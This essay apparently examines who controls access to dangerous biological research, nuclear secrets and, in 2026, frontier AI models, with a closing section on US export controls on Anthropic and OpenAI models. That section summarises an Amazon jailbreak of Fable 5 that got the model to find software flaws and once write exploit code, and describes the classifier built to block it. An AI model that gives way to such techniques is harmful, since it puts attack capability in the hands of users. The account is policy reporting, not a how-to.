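In 1995 the police arrested an American microbiologist who had ordered plague bacteria by mail. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, because possessing the bacteria was legal. Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in the fall of 2001, killing five people, Congress regulated possession too.

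The Patriot Act of 2001 keeps "restricted persons" away from the listed germs and toxins, called select agents. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, restricted persons include nonresident foreigners from designated countries and people with criminal records. A 2002 law created the present licensing system. A laboratory must tell the government which agents it wants, who will handle them, where, and for what purpose. The FBI checks each person's records, inspectors visit, and the laboratory must normally renew its registration at least every three years.

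Officials therefore have less room for favoritism here than in choosing a trusted partner for an AI model, because a statute lists the reasons for denying a person access. In 2024 they denied access to 18 people, seven of them for being in the country unlawfully, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Laboratories can still wait years to register. One of the seven new registrations that officials approved that year had been pending since 2019.

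In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two co-authors tested how the rules affected research. They gathered the published papers on anthrax and Ebola, counted the authors and institutions before and after 2002, and mapped who wrote with whom. For comparison, they used a common bacterium that was not on the list.

Contrary to expectations, research on anthrax and Ebola did not concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions. The number of papers and authors increased after 2002, and more organizations joined the research network. However, authors entered and left the field faster than before, which did not happen in research on a bacterium that was not on the control list. Joint papers with foreign scientists became more common for Ebola and rarer for some of the anthrax work.

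The largest change was in cost. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant cites Casman as saying that each $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and three afterward. Graber reports in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that the figure for Ebola fell from 14 to six.

The rules probably caused only part of that fall. Federal money for these agents surged at the same time, and new money often pays for buildings and newcomers who won't publish for years. A count of papers doesn't measure whether the work got better. But researchers' accounts suggest the rules had some effect. They told Casman that they spent grant money on guards, cameras and walls, and some said their work took twice as long. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, needed about a month to get into her laboratory's highest-security rooms in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months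 just to start training at the level below.

Costs like these are hardest on small laboratories, and some institutions gave up working with listed agents. Berger (2018) counts abandoned projects and the loss of an institution's ability to work with these agents among the indirect costs. The program oversaw 276 laboratories in 2017 and 230 at the end of 2024, when 8,902 people were approved to handle the agents. The Scientist reported in 2017 that government auditors had criticized the program's lack of independent oversight.

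The number of laboratories fell by a sixth in seven years, but the mix of institutions has barely changed since 2015. In 2024 universities made up 36 percent, state and local governments 29 percent, companies 17 percent, the federal government 13 percent and private nonprofits 5 percent. But only eight institutions have maximum-containment laboratories for the most dangerous listed agents. Five of them are federal and none is a company.

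Officials add agents to the list more readily than they remove them. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper, found no public criteria for removing an agent and called the system a "regulatory one-way street". Officials did remove several agents in January 2025, including the three bacteria most often held by laboratories registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Officials had been free to study the case for removal all along, but a laboratory that thought a listing unjustified had no published criteria to meet.

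### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two teams submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread among mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. The work was unclassified, so under NSDD-189 the US government could ask the journals for changes but not order them.

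The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would get the full papers.

Someone would have had to decide who needed the details. The editors were willing to consider cuts if the government set up a system for sharing what was removed, but it never did. Export law was one obstacle, since the exemption for published research might not have covered details sent only to selected foreigners. Distrust was another. Indonesia, where bird flu had killed more people than anywhere else, had stopped sharing its virus samples in 2007 because it feared that rich countries would turn them into vaccines it could not afford.

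In February 2012 the World Health Organization invited 22 people to Geneva, most of them flu specialists, and they favored publishing both papers in full. The American board met again in March to review revised versions, and it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to the NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this result. This was one dissenter's account, but the NIH did have a stake in the outcome, since it had funded the research and ran the board.

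Only one official, in the Netherlands, could legally stop either paper. The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to an American journal was an export under European rules on dual-use goods, so he needed a license. He could have gone to prison for breaking those rules. Fouchier at first said he would publish without a license, then applied under protest, and the government granted it in late April.

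Erasmus went to court, arguing that it had never needed permission because the European rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. In September 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government, reasoning that the research had a practical aim and that the paper contained more than public knowledge. In July 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether scientists need a license to publish, because Erasmus had by then received its license and no longer had anything to gain from the case.

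*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with full details. Authority was so scattered among the board, the NIH, the journals, the WHO and the Dutch government that nobody could enforce a compromise. Critics of concentrated power can count this as a success, while people who feared the papers can object that it left no one able to withhold even a few pages. No known attack or accident has been traced to the papers since, though nobody in 2012 could have known there would be none.

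### From a pause to a ban

After the flu dispute, American officials relied less on asking journals for cuts and more on their control of grants. They changed the rules repeatedly:

| Date | Rule | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Agencies check funded work on 15 agents for dual-use risks | The funding agency |
| September 2014 | Universities check the same kinds of work themselves | University committees, then the agency |
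| October 2014 | The White House pauses funding for some flu, SARS and MERS experiments | The agency's head, who could allow urgent work |
| December 2017 | The health department reviews proposals that could create a more dangerous pandemic germ | A department panel advises, and the agency decides |
| May 2024 | A policy covering many more agents, to start in May 2025 | Universities and agencies, with department review of the riskiest work |
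| May 2025 | A presidential order halts "dangerous gain-of-function" research | The White House and the agencies |
| July 2026 | A ban on funding such research, and review of anything close to it | One national review body advises, and the agency decides |

Some of the discretion in these rules benefited the scientists they were meant to restrain. The NIH eventually exempted about half of the 21 projects stopped by the 2014 pause. The panel that replaced the pause met in private and did not publish its reviews. In 2019 *Science* reported that the panel had approved flu projects in Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories without any announcement. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, complains that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead. Because officials kept the approvals secret, opponents of the research had no chance to challenge their reasons.

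President Trump's order of May 5, 2025, came one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The NIH stopped accepting proposals for the forbidden research and, in a June notice, said it would suspend or end existing projects and would not consider requests for exceptions. The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, but they took more than 14 months. About 40 projects stopped in the meantime. Roughly half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Disputed* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

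The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the old lists. It bans federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes, such as easier spread, and could seriously harm society. A single review body must examine any project that might fall under the ban before an agency can fund it. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

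The review body must name its members and report on its recommendations every year, which the 2017 panel did not do, but it may leave out anything that could compromise national security. It normally has 90 days to complete a review. It must finish within 30 if an agency head, after consulting two White House advisers, requests a faster review because the work is critical to national security. A faster review doesn't lift the ban, but government projects with a security purpose are more likely to get one.

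Scientists disagreed about the policy. *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the ban to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that this one could be too loose or too strict because its wording is vague. If he is right, reviewers will in practice decide what the rule covers, project by project.

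The ban applies to scientists who depend on government funding but not to companies spending their own money, whereas the Atomic Energy Act shut out private companies unless they worked for the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that federal policy generally doesn't cover private research except through the select agent rules. The 2026 policy encourages private laboratories to follow it and warns that those who don't may lose future grants and contracts, but making it binding on them would take an act of Congress.

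Because of this gap, fewer public institutions can do the research, but the total number of parties able to do it may not fall. The gap could also push risky work toward places that publish less. A wealthy company with no federal grants could run an experiment that a university can't, and would have no duty to report it unless it involved a listed agent.

The 2026 policy is also in tension with NSDD-189, Reagan's directive, because it lets the government require scientists to limit how they share unclassified results as a condition of funding. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the health department's preparedness office, states that officials do not intend to impede publication. Defenders can also say that nobody has a right to a grant and that a scientist may refuse the terms. But for a biologist with no other source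 of money, the condition works much like the restriction the directive was written to prevent.

The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until agencies have set up the review body and issued instructions to universities. Agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set up the body and until mid-November to issue the instructions, though another passage of the policy gives them until mid-January. Universities have until January to set up their own review committees.

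### What the government did in secret

On September 4, 2001, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects on germ weapons. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether intelligence agencies would notice. The factory had made only harmless bacteria. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified germ that Russian scientists had described.

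The Biological Weapons Convention's ban covers delivery equipment meant for hostile use, but members may keep germs for protective purposes. US officials disagreed among themselves about whether the bomblet was legal. They had also left the projects out of the voluntary reports that members exchange each year to build trust. That July the United States had rejected a proposed system of inspections, partly on the grounds that inspectors might learn biodefense and company secrets.

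Officials had good reasons to study these threats, since the Soviet Union had cheated on the same treaty and a defender needs to know what an attack might look like. But a private American who built a germ bomblet would have committed a serious crime, and if Iraq had secretly built one, Washington would hardly have accepted that it was for defense. Other governments couldn't judge whether an American project was defensive when they didn't know the project existed.

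The anthrax letters arrived a few weeks later. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, had sent them. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and in 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the danger came from an insider with years of authorized access. The government responded by vetting people with such access more closely, while paying for many more of them. It built a new biodefense center next to the Army's laboratory and planned to run it largely in secret.

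The narrower controls therefore did little to limit the state. Outside scientists could publish and, if they passed the checks, work with dangerous germs. But only officials could decide that a germ weapon counted as a defensive experiment and keep that decision from other countries and most of their own country.

### Who would get biological data and AI tools

AI developers can train models on biological data to predict or design new molecules and organisms. This has led to proposals to restrict access to the most sensitive data or the most capable tools. The proposals differ on who would choose the users.

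The US government bases its restrictions mainly on country. Since April 2025 the NIH has refused institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela access to its controlled databases, which mostly hold human genetic information. The 2026 policy does not cover purely computational research unless a listed foreign country, institution or person takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will instead monitor AI's use in biology. These rules can therefore exclude a foreign student because of an employer or address, whatever the student intends.

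Other proposals would base access on the user's credentials. In February 2026 a group of biosecurity researchers proposed in *Science* to keep most biological data open and put a small share of new data behind controls that grow stricter with the risk. Vetted researchers would work with the riskiest data on secure computers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, has urged developers of biological AI tools to manage access in a similar way. A professor at a large university would pass such checks more easily than an independent researcher, a new company, or a scientist at a little-known institute in a poor country, even though scientists in poor countries are often the first to face outbreaks.

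A third approach leaves data and models open but checks the people who order physical material. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and a number of scientists asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records. Many firms, rather than one office, would still decide who can buy. An honest customer wrongly refused by one seller could try another, unless the law made all sellers use the same list.

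## Who checked the people inside, and when the secrecy ended

The American germ-weapon projects revealed in 2001 had escaped outside review because almost nobody outside the government knew about them. Critics of secrecy expect insiders to use it to avoid review, and they expect secrecy rules to outlast the dangers that justified them. The nuclear program is a good test of both claims because a committee of Congress had a legal right to its secrets for 30 years, and officials have since opened many of the files. Historians can now compare the reasons for secrecy that officials gave in public with those they recorded in private.

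### The plutonium files

In January 1994 President Bill Clinton asked the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, made up of 14 private citizens, to investigate experiments in which the government had exposed people to radiation. He told agencies to show the committee any relevant file, secret or not. The committee's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* counts nearly 4,000 such experiments between 1944 and 1974, and several hundred secret, deliberate releases of radiation into the environment.

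In the most notorious experiments, which began near the end of the Second World War, doctors working for the bomb project injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn about the risks to workers. The injections could not help the patients, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the program in 1947, had no documents showing that the patients had consented. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because it revealed nothing that the rules still protected. A declassification officer overruled him in February 1947. According to the committee's chapter *The AEC's Reaction*, the officer warned of "a devastating lawsuit" and thought the report's cold tone would have a very poor effect on the public.

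In an April 1947 memo, Colonel O. G. Haywood turned this reasoning into a general rule. He told the commission's declassification staff to release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such documents as secret. The Deseret News (1994) printed the wording when the committee made the memo public. In July 1947, the heads of biology and health at the commission's Argonne laboratory said that releasing the plutonium reports would not harm the national interest. The commission still refused to release them, because the patients had not received the plutonium as treatment.

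Also in 1947, the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote that future experiments must offer the patient some hope of benefit. By November, he had written that they required "informed consent in writing". These rules were strict for the time, but the commission also used them to decide which old experiments it could reveal. The first 17 plutonium injections met neither rule, so they stayed secret.

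Officials meanwhile told the public that they kept secrets only for national security. The *ACHRE Report*, the committee's full findings, lists other ways they withheld information, including cover stories and flat denials. The commission's public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical papers before release until at least April 1949. A 1951 presidential order limited classification to national security, yet in the early 1970s officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason to hide details of the injections.

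This is the strongest evidence for the critics, because the officials recorded a motive that had nothing to do with foreign enemies, but it covers only a small part of the nuclear program. Most of the experiments used tiny amounts of radioactive material and probably harmed nobody, and doctors had openly published some of them. The government classified very few human experiments after about 1950. But AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgment that the secrecy had probably done more damage than the radiation. In a few cases, the secrecy had deprived patients or their families of the chance to seek compensation. Nobody can check the committee's judgment precisely, because the Department of Energy could find only fragments of the records of the insurance and declassification branches.

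Friedell and the Argonne scientists were insiders who argued for openness and lost. If a newspaper or a patient's lawyer had been able to read their arguments, the commission would have had to answer them.

### Counting secrets

Moynihan's commission studied the whole classification system, which by then covered 29 departments and agencies. It credited secrecy with protecting wartime codebreaking and President Richard Nixon's opening to China, but its report, *Rethinking Classification*, concluded that officials still classified more information than national security required. They often did so out of habit, giving more weight to the benefits of secrecy than to its drawbacks. The commission estimated that the government and its contractors spent more than $5.6 billion protecting classified information in 1995.

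Tom Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, which campaigns for the release of government records, had testified to the commission. In 2016 he told Congress that most of its recommendations "never happened" (Blanton, 2016). Some numbers did improve. The number of officials with the power to create new secrets fell from 4,010 in the Information Security Oversight Office's *FY 1997 Report to the President* to 1,661 in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Agencies reported 258,633 new secrets in 2005 and 39,240 in 2016, the lowest number on record according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017).

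However, officials also mark a document secret whenever it repeats or summarizes something already secret. The number of these decisions rose from 22.9 million in 2007 to 55.2 million in 2016, according to infoDOCKET (2017), a library news site. Email may explain much of the rise, since one secret can appear in hundreds of messages. The federation also warned that the agencies' counts were estimates that looked more precise than they were.

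After 2017 the public could no longer follow most of these figures. The Information Security Oversight Office's next report was 12 pages long, down from 69, and left out the number of new secrets and the cost, which had reached $18.39 billion, according to Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). In its latest report, the office says that the cost data are too erratic to support firm conclusions. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the office can't tell whether the spending or the accounting changed. It also examined nine of the guides staff use to decide what to classify and found faults in eight.

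Weber doubted that reviewers who depend on officials would overrule them. A federal appeals panel's record is one of the few counts of how often they do. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the White House, so nearly all of them work with secrets. In 2017 the panel fully upheld the agencies' decisions on 7 percent of the documents it reviewed. In 2024 it declassified 20 of 33 documents in full and six in part.

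So insiders do sometimes overrule other insiders. But the panel's record can't show how much of the whole system is overclassified, because people appeal when they have good reason to think a document harmless. The files it opened in 2024 included papers on Laos from 1961. The panel's larger weakness is that it is slow. It decided 14 appeals that year and had about 1,200 waiting. At that rate, deciding them all would take about 86 years. Clearing them would take about 20 if the panel also kept closing cases without a ruling at that year's pace and nobody filed another appeal.

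### The committee that was allowed to know

Congress had a stronger check on the nuclear program than on other secret work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both chambers, and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the committee used this right vigorously, demanding answers in a way that arguably has no equivalent today. Every atomic energy bill in either chamber went to the committee, and from 1954 the committee also authorized money for the commission. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says the executive branch could not play the House against the Senate, as it often did on other matters.

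This is evidence against the claim that secrecy leaves insiders unchecked. The Joint Committee could deny the commission money and write the laws that governed it, and in 1957 it held long public hearings on radioactive fallout. But it usually wanted more nuclear technology. Senator Brien McMahon, its chairman in 1949, urged President Harry Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. Other members of Congress couldn't see much of the information the committee relied on, so they had to trust the committee. And although the committee had a right to be informed and existed through nearly all of the period that Clinton's panel investigated, the plutonium injections became widely known to the public only in late 1993.

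Years later, some members of Congress still disagreed about whether the committee had worked. In 2004, when another commission proposed a similar committee for intelligence, a senior Republican Senate aide told Roll Call that the old one "wasn't really that effective" (*Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*). The aide, who opposed the new committee, gave no details.

The Atomic Energy Commission also had a conflict of interest, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. By the early 1970s, environmental groups and some of the commission's own scientists were challenging its safety rules at public hearings. In 1974 Congress split the agency. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed civilian plants. A second agency took over research, weapons and, as Quist records, the control of nuclear secrets, and it became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

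The split gave civilian reactors an outside regulator, but the Department of Energy kept judging the safety of its own weapons plants. Congress did not create an independent board to advise on their safety until 1988. The next year, federal agents raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado to investigate environmental crimes. Reform probably took much longer at the weapons plants partly because secrecy left neighbors and lawyers with far less to read about them. The plants also had a military mission that few politicians wanted to interrupt.

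### Whether the bomb enlarged the presidency

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had let a small group of leaders and experts make their decisions about nuclear war. He compared this to rule by guardians, the wise but unelected rulers of Plato's *Republic*. His main objection was that technical knowledge doesn't qualify anyone to make such choices. A physicist can estimate how many people a strike would kill but knows no better than other citizens whether killing them could be right. If Dahl was right, publishing more secrets would help citizens but would not by itself give them a say.

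The historian Garry Wills argued more broadly in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the wartime bomb project was the model for the modern presidency. President Franklin Roosevelt spent about $2 billion on a weapon most of Congress knew nothing about. After the war, the president alone could order a nuclear strike at any moment, and Wills thought this created a permanent emergency in which presidents claimed wider powers over war, spying and secrets.

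The decision to use the bomb rests with the president alone, as Wills says, but that rule is public and would work without secrecy. Truman kept the decision for himself partly so that generals would not make it. The Korean War and the wider Cold War also strengthened the presidency, so historians can't easily isolate the bomb's effect.

The law of secrecy gives Wills's argument mixed support. Congress wrote the rules for nuclear secrets and gave its own committee access to those secrets, while Truman set up the first government-wide system for other secrets by executive order in 1951. The Moynihan Commission found that Congress had done little about that system beyond holding occasional hearings. If secrecy enlarged the presidency, ordinary classification may therefore have contributed more than the born-secret rule. In support of Wills, Quist cites a finding that several of the bomb project's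 security methods later became standard across the government.

Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) complicates both accounts because it shows officials arguing about nuclear secrecy from the start. In August 1945 General Groves released an official history of how scientists had made the weapon, partly to settle what they could discuss. That November an expert committee advised him that the country would benefit from disclosing most of its secrets within years rather than decades. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to release more than the history had.

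In the 1990s Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released information on the nuclear stockpile, weapons tests and radiation experiments. Her department's outside advisers praised this progress in *Responsible Openness*. Wellerstein's evidence makes it hard to portray nuclear officials as simply wanting to hoard power. But it doesn't refute Dahl, because the officials who argued for openness were still deciding for the public what it could know.

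### What brought the rules to an end

Governments lifted some restrictions soon after the reason for them weakened and kept others for decades:

| Restriction | When the reason for it weakened | When it ended | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime patent secrecy orders | September 1945, when the war ended | Mostly November 1945 | Mass cancellation |
| Data on civilian reactors | By 1953, when other countries had published some of it | Mostly by 1955 | Industry demand and a new law |
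| Ban on *The Progressive*'s article | September 1979, when newspapers printed similar material | October 1979 | The government dropped its case |
| Export limits on strong encryption | From 1991, when PGP began to spread abroad | January 2000 | Mainly software companies' lobbying |
| GCHQ's discovery of public-key encryption | 1976, when outsiders published the idea | December 1997 | The agency's own choice |
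| Data from the plutonium injections | 1947, when Argonne's scientists saw no harm in release | 1971, on request | A scientist's persistence |

These cases can't show how long secrecy usually lasts, because outsiders can't count the secrets that are still kept. Some of those secrets, such as details of bomb design, should probably be kept. But the table suggests that commercial pressure worked better than appeals to principle at ending secrecy. Companies that wanted to build reactors or sell software had money at stake and allies in Congress, while historians and patients had neither.

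Courts mattered less than their reputation suggests. Lawsuits sometimes made a rule embarrassing or risky to defend, but none of the cases over *The Progressive*, Bernstein's cipher and Fouchier's bird flu paper ended in a final judgment against the rule.

Expiry dates have opened more files than any court has. In 1995 Clinton ordered that most secrets of historical value lapse after 25 years unless an agency justified an exemption. Agencies declassified an average of 12.6 million pages a year from 1980 to 1994, and 37.2 million in 2007. But they often use the exemptions. In 2016 they reviewed 102 million pages and released fewer than half.

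Records of the September 11 attacks are approaching the 25-year limit. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) criticizes the continued secrecy of two important sets, which the commission that created them wanted released. One is a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents received about al-Qaeda before the attacks. The other contains transcripts of 17 interviews, including those with the president and vice president.

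The 25-year rule doesn't cover Restricted Data or a related category called Formerly Restricted Data. Congress created the second category in 1954, when it let the commission move data on the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where the bombs were stored, into a category that soldiers could see with ordinary military clearances. Despite the name, this data is still secret, and releasing it normally takes the consent of both the Energy and Defense departments.

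People inside the government have tried to abolish this category for more than 30 years. Between 1992 and 1997, three studies commissioned by the Department of Energy recommended eliminating it, as did the draft of a fourth review. One of the three, by a National Academy of Sciences task force, questioned whether the country needed two parallel classification systems. The Moynihan Commission said that only Congress could make meaningful changes.

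The case for keeping some of this information secret is strong. In 2010 an Energy Department official said that the category included some of the most sensitive design information, such as how weapons are armed and detonated. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*, Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress the next year to let officials move such data back into Restricted Data, which has tighter protection. He did not ask Congress to abolish the category or to adopt the declassification board's proposal to treat records more than 25 years old like any others.

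The federation supported Chu's request as a way to empty the category. In *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info*, published in 2012 after the House approved the change, the federation suggested moving the sensitive designs back to Restricted Data, releasing harmless facts such as the sites of nuclear depots that no longer exist, and putting the rest under ordinary classification. But each department could block most of this plan, and the delay wasn't costing any industry money. The federation thought the White House would probably have to step in.

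The category is still in the Energy Department's rules. It also slows the release of other secrets, because the law requires officials to check historical records for nuclear data before opening them. A diplomatic file from the 1960s can stay closed until someone has made sure it doesn't mention where a warhead was stored.

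## What US controls on frontier AI did in 2026

Historians can judge nuclear secrecy because officials have opened many of the files. The US controls on AI models are only months old, and the White House has refused to release its main document about them. But the companies published accounts and reporters obtained some of the government's letters, so outsiders can work out who lost access to which models, for how long, and who decided.

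### A company's list and a president's order

Anthropic began by restricting its own model, Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model to a few dozen organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The group consisted of cybersecurity vendors, major technology companies and the US government, according to HSF Kramer, an international law firm. Their head start was short, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the abilities of Mythos by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

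President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Under the order, the NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out computer attacks. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else, and then work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it next. The public gets access after those partners, and the White House set no limit on how long the public may have to wait.

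Trump made all of this voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for releasing them. But that clause limits only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order did not define a covered frontier model, and the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part. On June 5, Trump also told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff.

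### Why a rule on foreigners shut out Americans

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, Lutnick told the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

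Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. Normally the Bureau of Industry and Security controls a product by publishing a rule that binds every exporter, often after inviting comments. With such a letter, the bureau tells a single company that it needs a license for a particular product, and the requirement takes effect at once. The bureau had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. As the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

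A chip company can obey such a letter by canceling shipments to certain customers. Anthropic's customers connect over the internet, and the company had no reliable way to check their nationality. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too, possibly including some of the people best able to fix the problem that worried the government. So within hours, the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter still allowed to use them. It later changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship.

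Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but uncertain. Export law can clearly cover a model's weights. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign staff and not its customers. Some of the model's answers, such as instructions for an attack, might count as controlled technology, though export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to some remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

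Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the order in court on June 23. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls this the first such lawsuit. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

### Two accounts of the flaw

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, tested Fable 5 and found a way around its safeguards, or a jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser.

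David Sacks, by then the former AI czar, gave the government's side. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a different account. It said that the letter contained no details and that officials had described their evidence only orally. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

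On June 30 Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had reviewed Amazon's report and run the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic also disclosed, as its first statement had not, that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested could do this too, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

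If these results are right, attackers could get elsewhere anything the order denied them. The government has not published technical evidence that contradicts the results, but outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat Anthropic's tests. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them.

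The improvement partly supports the government's side. In under three weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Sacks could argue that the company should have done this when officials first asked. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, which inconveniences ordinary programmers.

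Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein mentions reports that officials had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But two weeks after the order, the White House also restrained Anthropic's main rival.

### The staggered start of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 26 OpenAI began a preview for about 20 companies.

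OpenAI wrote publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees more bluntly in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI complied with the process but objected that it kept the best tools from users, developers and people who defend computer systems, and so did not want it to become the long-term default.

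On the same day, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a list of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. In its own post, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and a large amount of computing power for government testing and research. Some of these commitments built on nearly two years of cooperation.

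The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release on July 8, and OpenAI launched it the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The main changes in access were these:

| Dates | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| June 9 to 12 | Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic |
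| June 9 to 12 | Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| June 12 to 26 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | Anthropic, to comply with the Commerce Department's letter |
| June 26 to 30 | Mythos 5 | Listed US organizations | The Commerce Department |
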